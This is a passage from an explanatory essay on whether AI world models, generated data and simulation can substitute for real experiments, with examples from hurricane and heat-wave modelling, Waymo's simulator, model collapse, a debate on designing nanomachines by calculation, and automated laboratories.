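The first term rewards a strong storm at the chosen place. The second keeps the starting weather close to what really happened, and α sets how strictly. The third keeps out short-lived noise.

The altered Fiona turned west and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940. Changes to a nearby trough of low pressure, which merged with the hurricane, mattered more than changes to the hurricane itself. When the researchers altered only the hurricane's surroundings, the storm's pressure still fell to 954 hectopascals. They also found similar storms when they started from four other hurricanes.

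The new storm combines real weather with NeuralGCM's equations and learned corrections. According to the model, such a storm is possible, but the result doesn't show how likely it is. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to it, and the air in the trough was about as cold as the records for that time of year at two Virginia weather stations.

The storm's strength also depends on α, which the researchers chose. With α five times as large, the pressure reached about 940 hectopascals, and with no limit on the changes, it reached 896. A city could use such a storm to rehearse an evacuation, but an insurer would need to know how often to expect one. The model cannot represent the hurricane's core, and nobody knows how much that affects the result.

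Lancelin and colleagues studied the missing odds for heat waves. Their network could not reliably estimate the odds by itself, but it could identify which runs of a physics-based climate simulator were heading towards a heat wave. They started 400 runs and used the network at regular intervals to forecast how each would develop. A program then copied the runs that looked likely to produce a heat wave and stopped some of the others.

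If the program splits one run into two, each copy counts as half a run, which keeps the odds right. The method gave accurate odds for heat waves expected as rarely as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs gave accurate odds only for those expected about once in 50 years or more often. "Accurate" here means that the odds matched those from 50,000 runs of the same simulator. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether the simulator's odds match those of the real climate.

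### Waymo's simulated and real miles

Waymo simulates rare events of which its driverless cars have hardly any recordings. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate both camera images and the distance measurements from a car's laser sensors. Waymo demonstrated it with scenes such as an elephant in the road and a tornado. The information about such things comes largely from the general video that Genie 3 learned from.

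An error in how the elephant walks may not matter, because the car should stop for any large animal in its path. A flooded road is a harder test, because whether the car can drive through depends on the depth of the water, which can easily be wrong even in a convincing video.

The doubts Lee expressed in Understanding AI about Waymo's driving are now outdated, given the crash figures. The service has also grown, and in early 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

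Unusual situations remain difficult for driverless cars, as Lee expected. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and some Waymo cars blocked the streets while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, had said in October that driverless services rely on remote staff more than people might expect. Also in December, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

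### Why a model's own output adds no facts

If someone flips a bent coin ten times and gets six heads, a model fitted to those flips estimates the chance of heads at 60%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The model can then generate a million more flips, about 600,000 of them heads. If a statistician treated these as real, the standard error would seem to shrink to a twentieth of a percentage point. But the true chance could still easily be 50%, because the generated flips add no information about the coin.

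Processing data cannot increase the information they contain about the world, a rule called the data-processing inequality. The information in a model's output can therefore come only from its data and the assumptions its designers built in. For example, a programmer who knows that the mirror image of a ball's path is also a possible path can double the number of useful examples by mirroring every film. The extra information comes from the programmer's knowledge of symmetry.

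Training on generated data can also lose information. Suppose each new model in a chain learns from ten coin flips generated by the previous one. Chance differences build up until some model produces only heads or only tails. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, called model collapse, in Nature in 2024. Rare cases, which are often the ones a modeller most needs, tend to disappear first.

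Generated data can still make existing information easier to use. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, but nobody can identify those moves just by reading the rules. AlphaZero learned them by playing against itself. Lancelin's network likewise reduced the computation needed to find out what the climate simulator implied about heat waves. Checking a model's output against something outside the model can also add information. For example, a model may write a thousand programs and keep those that work when a computer runs them.

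Yang recommends that an agent do most of its practice in a world model and use occasional real trials mainly to collect data and test what it has learned. Each real result would improve both the world model and the agent. This could save a lot of time when one trial takes days or months, but only the real trials can reveal a cause missing from everything the model started with.

### Designing machines that nobody has built

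One question in the argument over Yudkowsky's nanomachines is whether calculation could replace these trials altogether. *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines the proposal from the viewpoint of a physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale. The proposal's supporters hope to build diamond-like structures by pressing reactive molecules together in exact positions, instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid.

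On LessWrong, someone who runs a company developing this technology argued that approximate calculations could not predict such reactions reliably. The commenter said the computing time for sufficiently accurate methods grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system makes the calculation take 128 times as long. Faster methods take eight or 16 times as long when the system doubles in size, but their errors can be larger than the energy difference that determines which reaction happens.

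The terms left out by a method that needs less computation may therefore determine the outcome. The commenter's main example was van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between nearby molecules, which matter a great deal in designs for tiny machines. Another was how atoms rearrange on the surface of silicon or gold. The commenter said that earlier simulations of diamond-building reactions had given very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory.

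Many modern versions of density functional theory, the approximation behind the OMol25 data, include a correction for van der Waals forces, so the commenter overstated the problem in saying that the theory ignores them altogether. But chemists tested these corrections against measurements or more accurate calculations of known molecules, which supports the commenter's broader point about needing something to check against.

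An opponent replied that how much computation today's methods need does not show what a far more intelligent designer could do. People had also thought protein folding computationally hopeless. Such a designer might find patterns in published data that people had missed, invent better approximations, or work only with structures that follow simple rules. The commenter answered that AlphaFold had a large archive of measured proteins, while no such archive exists for these machines. Many approximations could fit the published results equally well but give different predictions for a new machine.

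In a separate discussion, another participant argued that the designer could choose a machine whose behaviour is easy to predict. Nobody can calculate every swirl of turbulent water in a pipe, for example, but we can still predict that water will come out of the tap. The participant added that only one of an enormous number of possible designs has to work. Someone replied that engineers needed many experiments to find reliable designs for things like transistors. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* similarly argues that an experienced engineer can often get a new circuit board right first time because its chips are already well understood, but that nobody has nanoscale parts understood that well.

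A designer could also use only reactions that the calculation favours by a wide margin. But as with the margin for breaking carbon bonds, the designer can't know the margin is wide enough until someone finds out how large the calculation's errors are.

The two sides agreed more about finished machines than about how to make them. The company's head accepted that fast, approximate methods could work for parts that are large, rigid and slow enough not to break chemical bonds. Predicting the reactions that would build the first parts is harder, because those reactions make and break bonds. Nobody in the exchange proved that existing data are insufficient for predicting them, but the case for experiments is stronger here than for finished machines, because the designer has no tested margin to rely on.

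### Laboratories that run experiments by themselves

AI may be able to speed up experiments even if it cannot replace them. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described A-Lab, a laboratory in California where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. Software suggests recipes based on published ones and revises them when they fail. The team first reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, six of them only after revising a failed recipe.

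Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, disputed the results. They argued that the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns and that the laboratory had not made any new materials. In their view, many of the products were known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. An automated laboratory can therefore produce real measurements quickly and still reach wrong conclusions if the model that interprets them relies on a mistaken assumption.

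In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment whose outcome was easier to check. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. The companies demonstrated this for only one protein and one production system, so other proteins may need different mixtures.

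Both laboratories worked on processes that take hours or days and that a robot can safely repeat. Automation cannot do much to shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.
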